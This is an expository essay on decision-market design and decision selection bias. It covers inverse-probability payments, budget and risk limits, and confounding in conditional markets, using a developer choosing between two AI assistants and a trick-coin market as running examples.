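Ines believes the true chances are 0.70 for the candid assistant and 0.80 for the accommodating one, while the prices are 0.60 and 0.80. If she reports honestly, the candid assistant stays in second place and has a 5% chance of being chosen. If the developer draws it, she expects to earn 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20 dollars per dollar of stake, so she earns 5% of 0.20, or 0.01, on average. If she also pushes the accommodating assistant's price down to 0.69, the candid assistant leads and has a 95% chance. Correcting the candid assistant's price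 still earns her 0.01 on average. But there is now a 5% chance that the developer draws the accommodating assistant, and she then pays twenty times the usual rate for a forecast that is 0.11 below what she believes. This costs her 0.11² = 0.0121 dollars on average, so overall she expects to lose 0.0021.

Inverse-probability payments also remove the incentive to overstate the weaker option. In the earlier example, Ines expected to earn 0.2989 dollars by raising the candid assistant's price from 0.20 to 0.81, and nothing by reporting honestly. With inverse-probability payments, she expects to earn 0.3025 dollars by honestly reporting 0.75.

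### Why a random draw is not enough by itself

Giving each option a small chance of being tested does not solve the problem by itself, even though any forecast might then be scored. This table shows Ines's expected earnings per dollar of stake, and the middle row covers the case where the developer draws an option at random but does not change the payments.

| | Honest report (0.70 and 0.80) | False report (0.70 and 0.69) |
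|---|---|---|
| Max rule, ordinary payment | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 95%/5% draw, ordinary payment | 0.0005 | 0.0089 |
| 95%/5% draw, inverse-probability payment | 0.0100 | −0.0021 |

With ordinary payments, Ines earns about eighteen times as much by lying as by being honest, because lying gives her correction a 95% chance of counting instead of 5%. More randomness doesn't help much, since she would still gain from this lie if the leader had a 70% chance of being chosen and the runner-up 30%.

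Ordinary payments do work when the odds are fixed in advance, because then no report can change them. A developer could therefore follow the forecasts 90% of the time, toss a coin the other 10%, and refund every bet unless the coin made the choice. The leader would again have a 95% chance of release. Ines would expect to gain 0.0005 dollars from honesty and to lose a small amount from the lie, which are the figures in the bottom row divided by twenty. To give her the same reason to trade as before, the developer would have to multiply the stakes by twenty, and would then face the same large payments in the rare cases when bets stand.

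### Why no option can have a zero chance

The previous section's proof covered deterministic rules. Chen and colleagues extended it to rules that randomize among some but not all of the options, such as a draw between the top two of three. In a market, later traders may set the final forecasts, so honest reporting has to be a trader's best strategy whatever the final forecasts are. Suppose some set of final forecasts gives the candid assistant no chance of being chosen.

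1. Ines believes that the candid assistant's chance of endorsement is 0.70 and Marek believes it is 0.60. They agree about every other option.
2. The market closes at the forecasts that rule out the candid assistant, whatever Ines and Marek have reported along the way.
3. Every payment then depends on the panel's verdict on some other option. Ines and Marek agree on the odds of each such verdict, so they agree on how much any given report is worth.
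4. The same report must therefore be the most profitable one for both. Strict properness requires Ines's best report to be her own belief and Marek's to be his, and these differ.

In a decision market, a payment formula that makes honesty strictly best exists if and only if the decision rule has full support, meaning that every option has a chance of being chosen. The inverse-probability payment is such a formula for any rule with full support.

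The requirement is slightly looser when there is only one forecaster, whose own report sets each option's odds of being chosen. Chen and colleagues found that the developer's rule may then give an option no chance after certain exceptional reports. But every such report has others arbitrarily close to it that give every option a chance, and they doubt that the exception has any practical use.

### The other payments that work

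The simplest solution is to divide an ordinary score by d. Chen and colleagues also described all the others, each of which has two parts. The first part depends only on the report, and the forecaster receives it whichever option the developer draws. The second depends on the option drawn and the verdict on it, and the developer divides it by the probability of drawing that option.

Both parts come from a single strictly convex function of the whole report, which we can picture as a bowl. Each point represents a set of beliefs, and the bowl's height there is what a forecaster with those beliefs expects to earn by reporting them honestly. Each report selects the flat plane that touches the bowl from below at that point, and the forecaster's expected payment is the plane's height at their true beliefs. Since the plane lies below the bowl everywhere except where it touches, the forecaster expects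 to earn the most by reporting their true beliefs.

For example, the developer could charge a forecaster p² for each assistant, where p is the reported chance of endorsement, and pay 2p / d if the panel endorses the assistant drawn. The forecaster pays for both forecasts even though only one can win anything. For each assistant, a forecaster with belief q expects

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²,

which is highest when p = q. Here, as in every formula of the family, the part that depends on the verdict grows without limit as the chance of the draw approaches zero.

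### The developer's bill

Suppose a quadratic market on one assistant opens at 0.50 with a stake of 10,000 dollars. If that assistant is certain to be tested, the developer can lose at most 2,500 dollars, which happens when the price ends at 0 or 1 and the verdict matches. The maximum loss rises to 50,000 dollars if the assistant has a 5% chance of being tested, and to 250,000 dollars if the chance is 1%.

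The developer's largest payout is likely to come when the draw releases an assistant that traders expected to fail. Traders push the assistant's price close to zero, the draw releases it anyway, and the panel rejects it. If the assistant had a 1% chance of being released, the developer owes the traders a hundred times the usual reward for their correct forecast.

The developer's average cost does not depend on the odds of drawing each option. If the true chances are 0.70 and 0.80 and the prices end there, the developer pays an average of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 dollars per dollar of stake, whether it draws the runner-up half the time or once in a thousand. The odds affect how much the cost varies between draws. If a decision rule lets an option's chance of being drawn shrink towards zero as its forecast gets worse, no budget can cover the worst case.

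Chen and colleagues therefore suggest deriving each option's chance from the budget. Their rule, approx-max, uses the final prices to calculate the most the developer could owe on each option before any weighting. Dividing this amount by the budget gives the smallest chance the developer can afford to give that option. If these minimum chances add up to more than 1, the budget is too small. Otherwise, the developer gives all the remaining probability to the option it prefers.

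Suppose the markets on the two assistants open at 0.50 with a stake of 10,000 dollars and close at 0.70 and 0.80. Before weighting, the developer could owe 1,600 dollars on the candid assistant and 2,100 on the accommodating one.

| Budget | Chance of the candid assistant | Chance of the accommodating assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Below $3,700 | No rule fits | No rule fits |
| $3,700 | 43% | 57% |
| $32,000 | 5% | 95% |
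| $160,000 | 1% | 99% |

Each step closer to the max rule adds more to the required reserve than the last. Lowering the chance of releasing the weaker assistant from 5% to 1% requires another 128,000 dollars. If an option's price ends exactly where it started, the developer owes nothing on it, so the formula gives a minimum probability of zero and the rule loses full support. The developer therefore has to add a small positive minimum.

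If the minimum chance per option is fixed, adding options also reduces the forecasts' influence on the choice. When each of ten options must have at least a 5% chance, the top option can have at most 55%. With twenty options, each gets exactly 5%, and the forecasts have no influence.

### Rare and large payments

This theorem, too, assumes risk-neutral forecasters. If the developer were certain to test the candid assistant, Ines would win 700 dollars or lose 1,300 on an honest trade with a stake of 10,000 dollars. In the 95%/5% market, the same trade gives her a 95% chance of neither winning nor losing, a 3.5% chance of winning 14,000 dollars and a 1.5% chance of losing 26,000. Many well-informed people would turn that trade down. Chen and colleagues, writing about a single adviser, call risk neutrality a reasonable assumption when the reward is fairly small, but inverse-probability payments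 can make the reward very large.

Caution can also give a trader a reason to steer the choice again. Suppose the accommodating assistant stands at 0.705, which Ines thinks is correct. If she raises the candid assistant from 0.60 to 0.70, her honest forecast, it stays in second place and she risks losing 26,000 dollars. If she raises it to 0.706, it takes the lead, its chance of being chosen rises to 95%, and the most she can lose falls to about 1,460 dollars. The exaggeration lowers her average earnings by 36 cents. The developer is hardly worse off here, because the two assistants are almost equally good, but a more cautious trader would be willing to exaggerate more for the same protection.

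### Paying through tradable contracts

The developer may also struggle to collect 26,000 dollars from Ines if she loses. The developer could demand a deposit, but the amount depends on odds that nobody knows until the market closes. Wang and Pfeiffer designed a decision market in which traders buy contracts and can never lose more than they paid.

A contract pays 1/d dollars, instead of one dollar, if the developer draws its option, which had probability d of being drawn, and the stated verdict follows. Otherwise it pays nothing and, unlike with Hanson's voided bets, the buyer gets no refund. Wang and Pfeiffer proved that a payout of 1/d gives each trader the same expected earnings as the corresponding scoring rule.

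To raise the candid price from 0.60 to 0.70, Ines buys 2,000 endorsement contracts at an average of 65 cents, for 1,300 dollars. If the developer draws the candid assistant, which has a 5% chance of being drawn, and the panel endorses it, she receives 40,000 dollars. She could also have moved the price by selling 2,000 rejection contracts at an average of 35 cents. She would collect 700 dollars immediately and owe 40,000 dollars if the developer drew the candid assistant and the panel rejected it.

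| How Ines trades | Most likely result | Rare results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | $0 (95%) | +$14,000 (3.5%), −$26,000 (1.5%) | +$100 |
| Buying contracts on endorsement | −$1,300 (96.5%) | +$38,700 (3.5%) | +$100 |
| Selling contracts on rejection | +$700 (98.5%) | −$39,300 (1.5%) | +$100 |

Buying contracts protects Ines from ruin, but she now loses her money more than nineteen times out of twenty, even if her forecast is perfect. The developer takes on the risk instead, and its losses can be unlimited. Someone who buys one contract on endorsement of the candid assistant and one on its rejection pays exactly one dollar for the pair, leaves the price unchanged, and receives 20 dollars if the developer draws that assistant. The pair is a fair lottery ticket and adds no information to the market. Someone who spends 50,000 dollars on such pairs could leave the developer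 owing a million dollars, so no reserve set aside in advance is certain to be enough.

If traders may only sell contracts to the developer, the developer's largest possible loss is known beforehand and does not depend on the odds, but traders may owe large sums. Wang and Pfeiffer also consider paying outside insurers to take the other side of the lottery tickets. The developer could then move closer to the max rule at a predictable cost, though someone would still have to bear the risk of an unlikely draw.

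### Forecasters who trade more than once

Inverse-probability payments still guarantee honesty only for each report by itself, so a trader who plans to report again can mislead the others first.

Chen and colleagues point out that if what traders know about one option reveals nothing about the others, a decision market with these payments gives them the same incentives as a set of separate prediction markets. Existing results on prediction markets then apply. If traders consider only their current report, prices come to reflect everything the traders know. If traders plan ahead and each responds rationally to the others, prices get closer to reflecting all of that knowledge as the number of rounds grows.

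Chen and colleagues leave the question open for cases where knowledge about one option also bears on another, as it does with the two assistants. Someone who has learned that panel members dislike unsolicited criticism knows something about both assistants, and could mislead people in one market to profit in the other. The guarantee also covers only what a trader believes at the time of the trade, not information that arrives later.

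### Forecasters with a stake in the choice

Inverse-probability payments make traders indifferent to the odds only if they have no other reason to prefer one assistant. Suppose Marek works for the developer and will receive a 500-dollar bonus if it releases the accommodating assistant. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* proposes a compensation rule for such forecasters. The developer pays Marek a strictly proper score and deducts 500 dollars if it releases the accommodating assistant. The bonus and the deduction cancel, so his total earnings depend only on his score.

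Marek may then prefer to say nothing and hope for the bonus. To keep him participating, the developer can add 500 dollars to the payment in every case. He then receives his score alone if the developer releases the accommodating assistant, and his score plus 500 dollars if it releases the candid one, which in effect compensates him for losing his bonus. Boutilier notes that this makes sense only when the forecaster's interest is small compared with the developer's, or when the two mostly agree.

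The developer must also know how large Marek's interest is. On a stake of 10,000 dollars, a forecast that is off by x costs Marek 10,000 × x² dollars on average. If the developer underestimates his interest by 100 dollars, Marek can misstate a probability by up to 0.10 to change the choice without losing money overall. If the underestimate is 400 dollars, he can misstate it by up to 0.20. Boutilier proved general limits of this kind, which depend on the size of the developer's error and on how steeply the penalty for false reports rises. Since a false report does harm only if it changes the decision, he suggests making the penalty steepest near the forecasts at which the decision would change.

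Boutilier's model assumes that the choice does not affect the verdict, but its deduction can be combined with an inverse-probability payment, which works even when the choice does affect the verdict. Marek's expected bonus and expected deduction then cancel out, whatever the probability of releasing the accommodating assistant, and the rest of his payment rewards honesty as before.

The method is harder to use in a market, where Boutilier found no way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to the number of experts with a stake in the decision. If 200 employees each stood to gain $500, the subsidy could approach $100,000. He argues that a company usually has a rough idea of what its own managers want. But a developer that opened its market to the public would know almost nothing about the interests of anonymous traders, some of whom may care about how an AI behaves for reasons that are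 hard to value in money.

### Keeping the promise to draw at random

Once the markets close, the random draw may select the candid assistant at 0.70 when the accommodating one stands at 0.80. The developer trusts these forecasts, so it will be tempted to ignore the draw. Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep a promise to follow it. In their example, a manager must sometimes hire the slower programmer, which they call "simply not credible behavior". They say that decision markets probably need a more credible design before anyone can use them. Wang (2023), in *Decision Markets Implementations*, describes the same commitment as a barrier to practical use, and gives the example of a doctor who would have to choose a treatment with a worse forecast.

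If traders are sure that the developer will ignore an unfavourable draw, the runner-up has no real chance of release and the impossibility result applies. Partial doubt also weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose Ines thinks the developer will honour an unfavourable draw only some of the time and otherwise release the leader, but will still calculate payments from the announced odds. She then expects a smaller reward for honestly correcting the runner-up's price and a smaller penalty for understating the leader's. In the 95%/5% example, pushing the accommodating price down to 0.69 becomes more profitable than honesty if she thinks the developer has less than about a 47% chance of honouring an unfavourable draw.

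A public lottery could prove that the draw was fair, but it could not force the developer to act on the result. Chen and colleagues note, however, that the developer need not announce the odds in advance. It can look at the final forecasts, choose any odds that give every option a chance, and weight the payments accordingly. Traders need to trust only that every option will have a chance and that the weights will match the odds actually used.

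### The Massey University experiment

In doctoral research at Massey University in New Zealand, Pansye ElKashef tested whether these differences in incentives affect the accuracy of market prices. ElKashef recruited 96 people for twelve laboratory sessions in 2020. They traded contracts on whether an urn was the red type, with eight red balls and two blue ones, or the blue type, with two red balls and eight blue ones. The two types were equally likely. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the urn and then had one minute to trade.

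In the main part of the experiment, four people traded on two urns at once. Two had seen a ball from the first urn and two had seen a ball from the second. Each session used one of three rules for eight rounds:

- The experimenter revealed both urns and paid for all correct contracts, as in two ordinary prediction markets.
- The experimenter revealed only the urn with the higher price for red.
- The experimenter drew the urn with the higher red price with a probability of 75% and the other with a probability of 25%. Winning contracts paid 1.33 dollars or 4 dollars accordingly, as the theorem requires.

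ElKashef knew which balls the participants had seen, and so could calculate the correct probability for each urn. The probability for red was about 0.94 after two red balls, 0.50 after one of each color, and 0.06 after two blue balls. The average distance between the final price and the correct probability was as follows.

| Rule | Average error |
|---|---|
| Both urns revealed | 0.198 |
| Higher-priced urn revealed | 0.252 |
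| Weighted 75%/25% draw | 0.224 |

Prices followed the private signals under all three rules, but revealing only the higher-priced urn produced significantly larger errors than revealing both. Errors under the weighted draw fell in between and did not differ significantly from those under either alternative. The experiment supports the claim that the max rule makes prices less accurate, but it does not show that a weighted draw restores the lost accuracy.

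The clearest difference appeared when both balls from an urn were blue, in which case the price for red should have been about 0.06. It averaged 0.19 when the experimenter revealed both urns, 0.29 under the weighted draw and 0.36 when only the higher-priced urn counted. The difference in error between the last two conditions was statistically significant, but not when ElKashef measured error in log odds, which gives more weight to mistakes near 0 and 1. ElKashef suggests that traders avoided contracts on blue because buying them made the urn less likely to be revealed.

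This effect may have been stronger because contracts on an unrevealed urn were worth nothing, whereas Hanson's proposal would have refunded them. Under the second rule, a trader who bought a contract after seeing a blue ball therefore risked losing the whole purchase price. The statistical analysis also treats 384 urn markets as separate observations, although the same eight people produced all 32 markets in a session, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than reported.

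Complexity also seems to matter. The participants who later had both urns revealed had an average error of 0.138 in an earlier stage with one urn and two traders. Adding a second urn raised their error to 0.198, an increase about as large as the one from revealing only the higher-priced urn instead of both. The weights of 1.33 and 4 were also small compared with the twentyfold payments of a 95%/5% draw, which might confuse or deter traders far more.

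Other evidence is also mixed. According to ElKashef, a 2016 thesis by Forsell found that decision markets were less accurate than prediction markets, whether or not their payments rewarded honesty, and that the two kinds of decision market did not differ significantly. Wang simulated markets in which computer programs learned from experience how to forecast. When the top-rated option was always chosen, three programs learned to distort their reports strategically, yet their combined forecast was accurate.

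## Endorsement that accompanies a choice and endorsement caused by it

So far the problem has been that forecasters may not report what they believe. But even honest forecasts can mislead the developer because of decision selection bias, the difference between the outcome expected given that an option is chosen and the outcome that choosing it would cause.

### A candid assistant for a trusting public

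Suppose the public either trusts AI companies or is wary of them, and traders consider the two equally likely. How likely the panel is to endorse each assistant depends on which is true.

| | Trusting public | Wary public | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Accommodating | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The accommodating assistant does better by five percentage points whether the public is trusting or wary. But the developer thinks candour works only with people who already trust it, so it runs a private survey and adopts the candid assistant 90% of the time if the public is trusting and 10% of the time if the public is wary.

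Traders know about this habit but can't see the survey. If the developer adopts the candid assistant, the public is probably trusting, so the chance of endorsement is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76. If it adopts the accommodating one, the public is probably wary, and the chance is 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.49. Honest traders therefore price the candid assistant 27 points above the accommodating one, even though the accommodating one would do better. The traders have made no mistake, because over many such decisions the panel would endorse the candid assistant 76% of the times the developer adopted it.

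Statisticians write the first kind of number as P(endorsed | candid) and the second as P(endorsed | do(candid)), where "do" means that somebody sets the choice regardless of the circumstances. Here they are 0.76 and 0.60. The panel votes a year after the decision, so its verdict can't have caused the choice, but public trust comes before both and affects both, which makes it a confounder.

*Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compares conditional markets with observational studies, which also can show a correlation without establishing its cause. Its example is a play-money market that put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and an implied 5.4% if it did not. Clashes between aircraft might explain the difference, but a declaration would also show that NATO's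 leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might start a nuclear war in some other way.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), an earlier post by the forum user Anders_H, gives an example in which the choice has no effect on the outcome. There are seven equally likely states of the world, and North Korea attacks the United States in two of them regardless of who becomes president. The first candidate wins in three states, including one with an attack, and the second wins in the other four, including the other attack. The chance of an attack is therefore 1/3 given that the first candidate wins and 1/4 given that the second does. Voters who read these chances as effects of the election would choose the second candidate to reduce a risk that is the same under both.

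One possible fix is to run a separate market for each combination of assistant and public mood, then average over the moods. With the figures in the table, this gives the correct values, 0.60 and 0.65. Anders_H doubted that it was practical. Ten yes/no confounders already require 2,048 markets for two assistants, nearly all of which end in refunds, and people may disagree about what the confounders are. Anders_H was more hopeful about a binding promise to choose only by the final prices, since the developer's private survey could then not affect the choice.

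### The coin market on Manifold

Dynomight devised a thought experiment in which the developer keeps that promise and early prices still mislead. In 2025 Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money forecasting site Manifold, turned it into a real market. Hanson reproduces the rules:

- Coin A lands heads 60% of the time.
- Coin B is a trick coin that lands the same way every time. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails.
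- Twenty-four hours before the markets close, everyone learns which kind of coin B is.
- When the markets close, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price. A contract on that coin pays one dollar for heads and nothing for tails, and the organizer cancels the market on the other coin.

Before the announcement, coin A is the better choice by one percentage point. Coin B nevertheless traded at around 90 cents.

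Suppose a trader buys a contract on coin B at price u before the announcement. With probability 0.59 the trader learns that B always lands heads. Its price rises towards one dollar, the organizer flips it, and the trader gains 1 − u. With probability 0.41 it turns out always to land tails. Its price collapses, the organizer flips coin A, and the trader gets u back. The expected profit is

0.59 × (1 − u) + 0.41 × 0 = 0.59 × (1 − u),

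which is positive at any price below one dollar. The break-even price is therefore one dollar for a coin that lands heads 59% of the time.

A trader might allow for some chance that the wrong coin wins even after the announcement. Hanson calls this chance α and supposes that it is the same whichever kind of coin B is. The contract now pays a dollar with probability 0.59(1 − α) and becomes worthless with probability 0.41α, so

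break-even price = 0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

At α = 1% this is 99 cents, and it falls to 90 cents when α is about 14%. Manifold's traders may have worried that much about a botched ending, or they may have wanted some profit for tying up their play money. Either way, the worse coin had the higher price in the experiment, as Dynomight predicted.

The market still led to the right choice. After the announcement, B was worth either one dollar or nothing and A was worth 60 cents, so the better coin had the higher final price. Choosing the coin with the higher final price gives heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.836, which is much higher than the probability from committing to either coin at the start. The high price does harm only if somebody acts on it before the information arrives or takes it as a measure of how good coin B is.

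### The argument against every payment formula

Dynomight also argued that no change to the payments can make traders bid what they believe an option is worth. Let x be what a trader pays for a contract, y the final price, and z the verdict, which is 1 if the panel endorses the assistant and 0 if it does not. If y is below some threshold c, the assistant is rejected and the trader gets x back. Otherwise, the payment f(x, y, z) can be any formula.

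Suppose the threshold is 0.50. Ines and Marek both think there is an even chance that the candid assistant's price will end above it. If it does, they both think the panel would endorse the assistant with probability 0.80. They also agree about how high the price is likely to go. They disagree only about the cases in which the price ends below 0.50. If the developer adopted the assistant in those cases too, Ines thinks the chance of endorsement would be 0.40 and Marek thinks 0.10. Overall, Ines puts the chance of endorsement at 0.60 and Marek at 0.45.

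Both traders will pay the same amount for a contract that uses any formula of this type, because they hold identical beliefs above the threshold and get their money back below it. Since they disagree by 15 points about what adoption would cause, the price cannot reveal both beliefs.

The proof is correct, but it relies on the refund. It resembles the proof that honest forecasts require full support, in which two forecasters disagreed only about something the developer would never test. If the developer sometimes adopts an assistant whose price ends below the threshold, the formula can depend on the verdict in that case too, and the argument no longer applies.

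Dynomight described such a formula in 2022. In the example, a blogger receives appeals from banned commenters, and a market predicts whether each appeal would succeed if read. The blogger reads every appeal priced above 25%. For each of the others, the blogger rolls a ten-sided die, and if the die comes up 10, reads the appeal and multiplies all bets on it by ten. This is an inverse-probability payment, with a weight of 1 above the threshold and 10 below it. The impossibility argument shows that changing the payments can't remove the bias as long as the choice stays deterministic, and the full-support theorem implies the same.

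### Price, information, decision

Hanson accepts that the coin market's early prices were badly biased but calls this a minor flaw, because the bias arises only when relevant information comes out between the price and the decision. Without such information, a trader learns nothing further about the world from seeing which option won. Anders_H gave much the same timeline when readers asked how the confounder worked.

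Hanson therefore recommends that the decision maker let people with access to its information trade, and announce the timing of the decision just before making it. In the example of the two assistants, the staff who ran the survey would trade on its results. They would push the prices towards 0.80 and 0.85 if the public is trusting, and towards 0.40 and 0.45 if it is wary. The accommodating assistant leads in both cases, so the developer can follow the final prices without consulting the survey again. Hanson's post *Decision Selection Bias* adds that the organizer should measure prices over a short, known period and pay extra for information just before that period, so that people don't withhold news until measurement begins.

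Dynomight answered the advice about timing with a hypothetical case in which nobody knows when the decision will come. Every day the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the markets close immediately, on a 2 everyone learns which kind of coin B is, and on any other number nothing happens. The close and the announcement are equally likely to come first.

If B leads before the announcement, half the time the markets close early and the organizer flips B, which lands heads with probability 0.59. Otherwise the announcement comes first, and bets on B stand only if B always lands heads. A contract on B therefore pays a dollar with probability 0.59, and the bet stands with probability 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.795. The break-even price is 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents. B leads A until an early close, so the organizer then flips B, even though it is the worse coin.

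With these two coins, that mistake lowers the chance of heads by one percentage point, but the drop could be larger with other coins. If b is the chance that the trick coin always lands heads, the same calculation gives a price of 2b / (1 + b), which exceeds 0.60 whenever b is above about 0.43. So the market could pick a coin whose chance of heads is 17 points lower than its rival's.

Hanson's solution divides the uncertain choice into a series of definite ones. Just before each moment when it might decide, the organizer runs a market with three options: flip A now, flip B now, or decide later. For the first two options, no news can arrive between the pricing and the flip, so the correct prices are 0.60 and 0.59. Waiting is equally likely to end in an early close, when A is the better choice, or in an announcement, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.836 = 0.718 if delay does no harm. The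 organizer therefore waits, and flips coin A if it has to decide before the announcement.

This answers the objection about timing, as long as the prices reflect what traders believe. But "decide later" may win many times in a row, and each time the organizer refunds every bet on flipping a coin immediately. Traders then have no strict incentive to price those two options correctly, for the same reasons that apply to any rejected option under the max rule.

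Hanson also argues that serious cases are rare. In the example in *Decision Selection Bias*, a company's board is deciding whether to keep or dismiss its chief executive. The board knows exactly what the company's shares would be worth under each choice, while traders know only that the pair of values lies somewhere in an oval. Traders estimate each value by averaging over the part of the oval where the board would make that choice. For one oval, chosen to be a bad case, the estimate for keeping the chief executive is higher even though dismissal is better on average. Hanson then varies the correlation between the two values and finds few cases in which the market's advice is wrong.

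### Options designed to exploit the bias

That calculation takes the options as given, but people who propose options can choose ones that benefit from the bias. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how this can happen in an organization owned by holders of a digital token. The organization approves a proposal if the token's price conditional on approval is at least 2% higher than its price conditional on rejection.

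Someone asks this organization for $600,000 for an advertising campaign. The campaign will be worth $1.2 million if a major exchange joins, which has a 20% chance of happening, and $100,000 otherwise. On average the organization would lose $280,000. But if the news about the exchange will arrive while the markets are open, the plan will tend to be approved when the news is good. In that case the organization gains $600,000, which the example equates with a 2% rise in the token, just enough for approval. The proposer therefore has a reason to submit the plan before settling its most important detail. The post acknowledges that the example overstates the effect, because some plans will also pass when the news is bad, which lowers the price conditional on approval.

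A company could do the same with an AI assistant by entering it in the decision market before deciding how it will handle users' mistakes. Hanson's advice to set a definite time for the decision helps only if the developer also requires every option to be fully specified before trading starts.

### A market that creates its own confounder

A more ambitious objection to Hanson's reply is that the confounder need not come from outside. Suppose a futarchic government is asked to build an enormous bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity, and the bull costs more than it is worth. If traders believe that such monuments get approved only in good times, they will treat approval as good news about the economy. The price of national welfare given approval then rises, the price given rejection falls, and the government builds the bull.

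Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is ten points higher in good times, and the bull lowers welfare by one point in either case. If the market approves the bull in 75% of good times and 25% of bad ones, the probability of good times is 75% given approval and 25% given rejection. Expected welfare is then 10 × (0.75 − 0.25) − 1 = 4 points higher given approval than given rejection, even though the bull itself lowers it by one. Conversely, the market could reject a bailout that might help, because approving one looks like a sign that a crisis is coming.

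The critics who make this argument call such beliefs superstitions and compare them to a sunspot equilibrium in economics, where people coordinate on a signal that matters only because everyone thinks it does. They say a trader who priced only the bull's real effect would lose money. They also expect the problem to be worst when each trader knows little about the economy, which is when a market should be most useful.

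Suppose the developer choosing between the two assistants now runs no survey and follows the final prices, but traders believe that candid assistants win only when the public is trusting. The public is trusting, and the traders who know this have pushed the candid assistant's price to 0.80. The accommodating assistant's price is 0.45 because traders assume it would win only with a wary public. The developer adopts the candid assistant, refunds the bets on the other, and never discovers that 0.45 was wrong.

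A trader with little money can't profit from the error. Buying a few accommodating contracts at 0.46 leaves that assistant in second place, so the developer refunds the purchase. If the assistant did win through other people's trades, that would suggest the public is wary. Ines has enough money to raise the accommodating price from 0.45 to 0.85, which gets that assistant adopted. She knows it won because of her trade and not because the public is wary, and she expects to earn (0.85 − 0.45)² = 0.16 dollars per dollar of stake.

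The superstition therefore lasts only while nobody who understands the situation can move the price enough to change the choice, or while those who can are afraid that better-informed traders will come after them. This fear follows Hanson's sequence, with other traders' private knowledge as the late information. Fixing the moment of decision reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because every trader except the last could still be followed by better-informed ones. To support the claim that harmful choices would be the normal result of futarchy, the bull example would have to be supplemented with a reason why large, informed traders would stay away.

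The critics' main evidence from practice comes from Ford, which in the mid-2000s ran internal markets on whether a new feature would attract enough customer interest if Ford tested it in conventional market research. The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that high prices were roughly accurate, while low and middling ones were much too optimistic. No feature that traded below its starting price reached the required level of interest. The critics suspect that employees reasoned any feature worth testing must have some merit.

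This is weak evidence for decision selection bias. If Ford had tested only the promising features, prices that allowed for this would have matched the test results. Selection can explain the overly high prices only if employees overestimated how selective Ford was. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also learned afterwards that Ford had never shown some of the features to customers, so some of the apparent failures may be untested features. Ford may have cancelled the bets on those features instead of settling them at zero.

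### Forecasting the price on the eve of the decision

In January 2026 Hanson added a note to the post on selection bias, pointing to a possible solution by the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Mantic Monday*, Alexander proposes adding a second layer of markets on top of ordinary conditional markets. Traders in the second layer predict what the prices in the first will be on the day before the decision. By then traders will know about most of the events that might have influenced both the decision and the outcome.

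Alexander's example is an election in which one party's policies would always add three percentage points more to economic growth than the other's. There is a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil, which would raise growth under either party and make the less effective party likely to win. The ordinary conditional prices differ by only about 1.4 points, because a win for the less effective party is evidence of an oil strike. The second layer averages the eve-of-election prices with and without oil, weighted by the probability of each case, and shows the full three-point difference.

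In theory, the method also works for the coins. After the announcement, coin B's price is one dollar with probability 0.59 and zero with probability 0.41, so a contract that pays B's closing price is worth 59 cents at the start. The same contract for coin A is worth 60 cents.

But the second layer pays out according to the closing price of both coins, and the organizer flips only one. Suppose everyone learns that B always lands tails. A trader who owns contracts on B's closing price can buy B up to 59 cents without risk, since A still leads at 60 and the organizer will refund the purchase. If people expected this every time, the starting value of the second-layer contract would be 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.59, or about 83 cents. Traders who had sold such contracts could push the price back down, also without risk, and B would never be flipped to show who was right. Alexander's proposal deals with news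 that arrives before the eve of the decision, but it relies on an accurate price for an option that is about to lose.

Alexander concedes that some confounding could remain if voters act on private knowledge that hasn't reached the market by election eve. Manifold's users set up derivative markets on the two coins, and coin B's main price stayed high. This did not test Alexander's idea, which takes its estimate from the derivative markets and leaves the main markets as biased as before.

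### Testing randomization with the two coins

Randomization is the remedy that Hanson, Dynomight and their critics all discuss, and they disagree about how much of it is needed. The coins let us compare the different versions. Suppose the organizer draws the coin with the lower price with probability f and the other coin the rest of the time, and refunds bets on the coin it does not flip. If B always lands heads, it leads after the announcement and gets flipped with probability 1 − f. If it always lands tails, it trails and gets flipped with probability f. The break-even price before the announcement is

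0.59(1 − f) / [0.59(1 − f) + 0.41f].

This is the earlier formula with f in place of α, because a deliberate random draw affects a trader the same way as an accidental wrong choice. At f = 5%, it gives 0.96. The table compares this with other rules.

| Rule | B flipped if always heads | B flipped if always tails | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price always wins | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
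| 95%/5% draw, ordinary payment | 95% | 5% | 0.96 |
| 70%/30% draw, ordinary payment | 70% | 30% | 0.77 |
| 95%/5% draw, inverse-probability payment | 95% | 5% | 0.59 |
| Fair toss 5% of the time, only those bets settled | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.59 |

With ordinary payments, B's price would fall below A's only if the organizer gave the trailing coin at least about a 49% chance of being chosen, which amounts to ignoring the market. The critics are right that a little randomness is nearly useless by itself.

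Inverse-probability payments correct the price completely. A buyer of coin B at price u now gains (1 − u) / 0.95 in 95% of the cases where the coin always lands heads, and loses u / 0.05 in 5% of the cases where it always lands tails. The probabilities cancel, so the expected profit is 0.59 × (1 − u) − 0.41 × u = 0.59 − u. A trader breaks even at 59 cents, the true chance of heads, even though the organizer follows the final prices 95% of the time.

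The last row is the scheme from the previous section in which bets stand only when a coin toss makes the choice. Dynomight also suggested it in 2022, using a twenty-sided die to decide whether the organizer tosses the coin. Whether a bet on B stands then doesn't depend on which kind of coin B is. The post on gatekeepers recommends the same separation as a defence against proposals like the advertising campaign.

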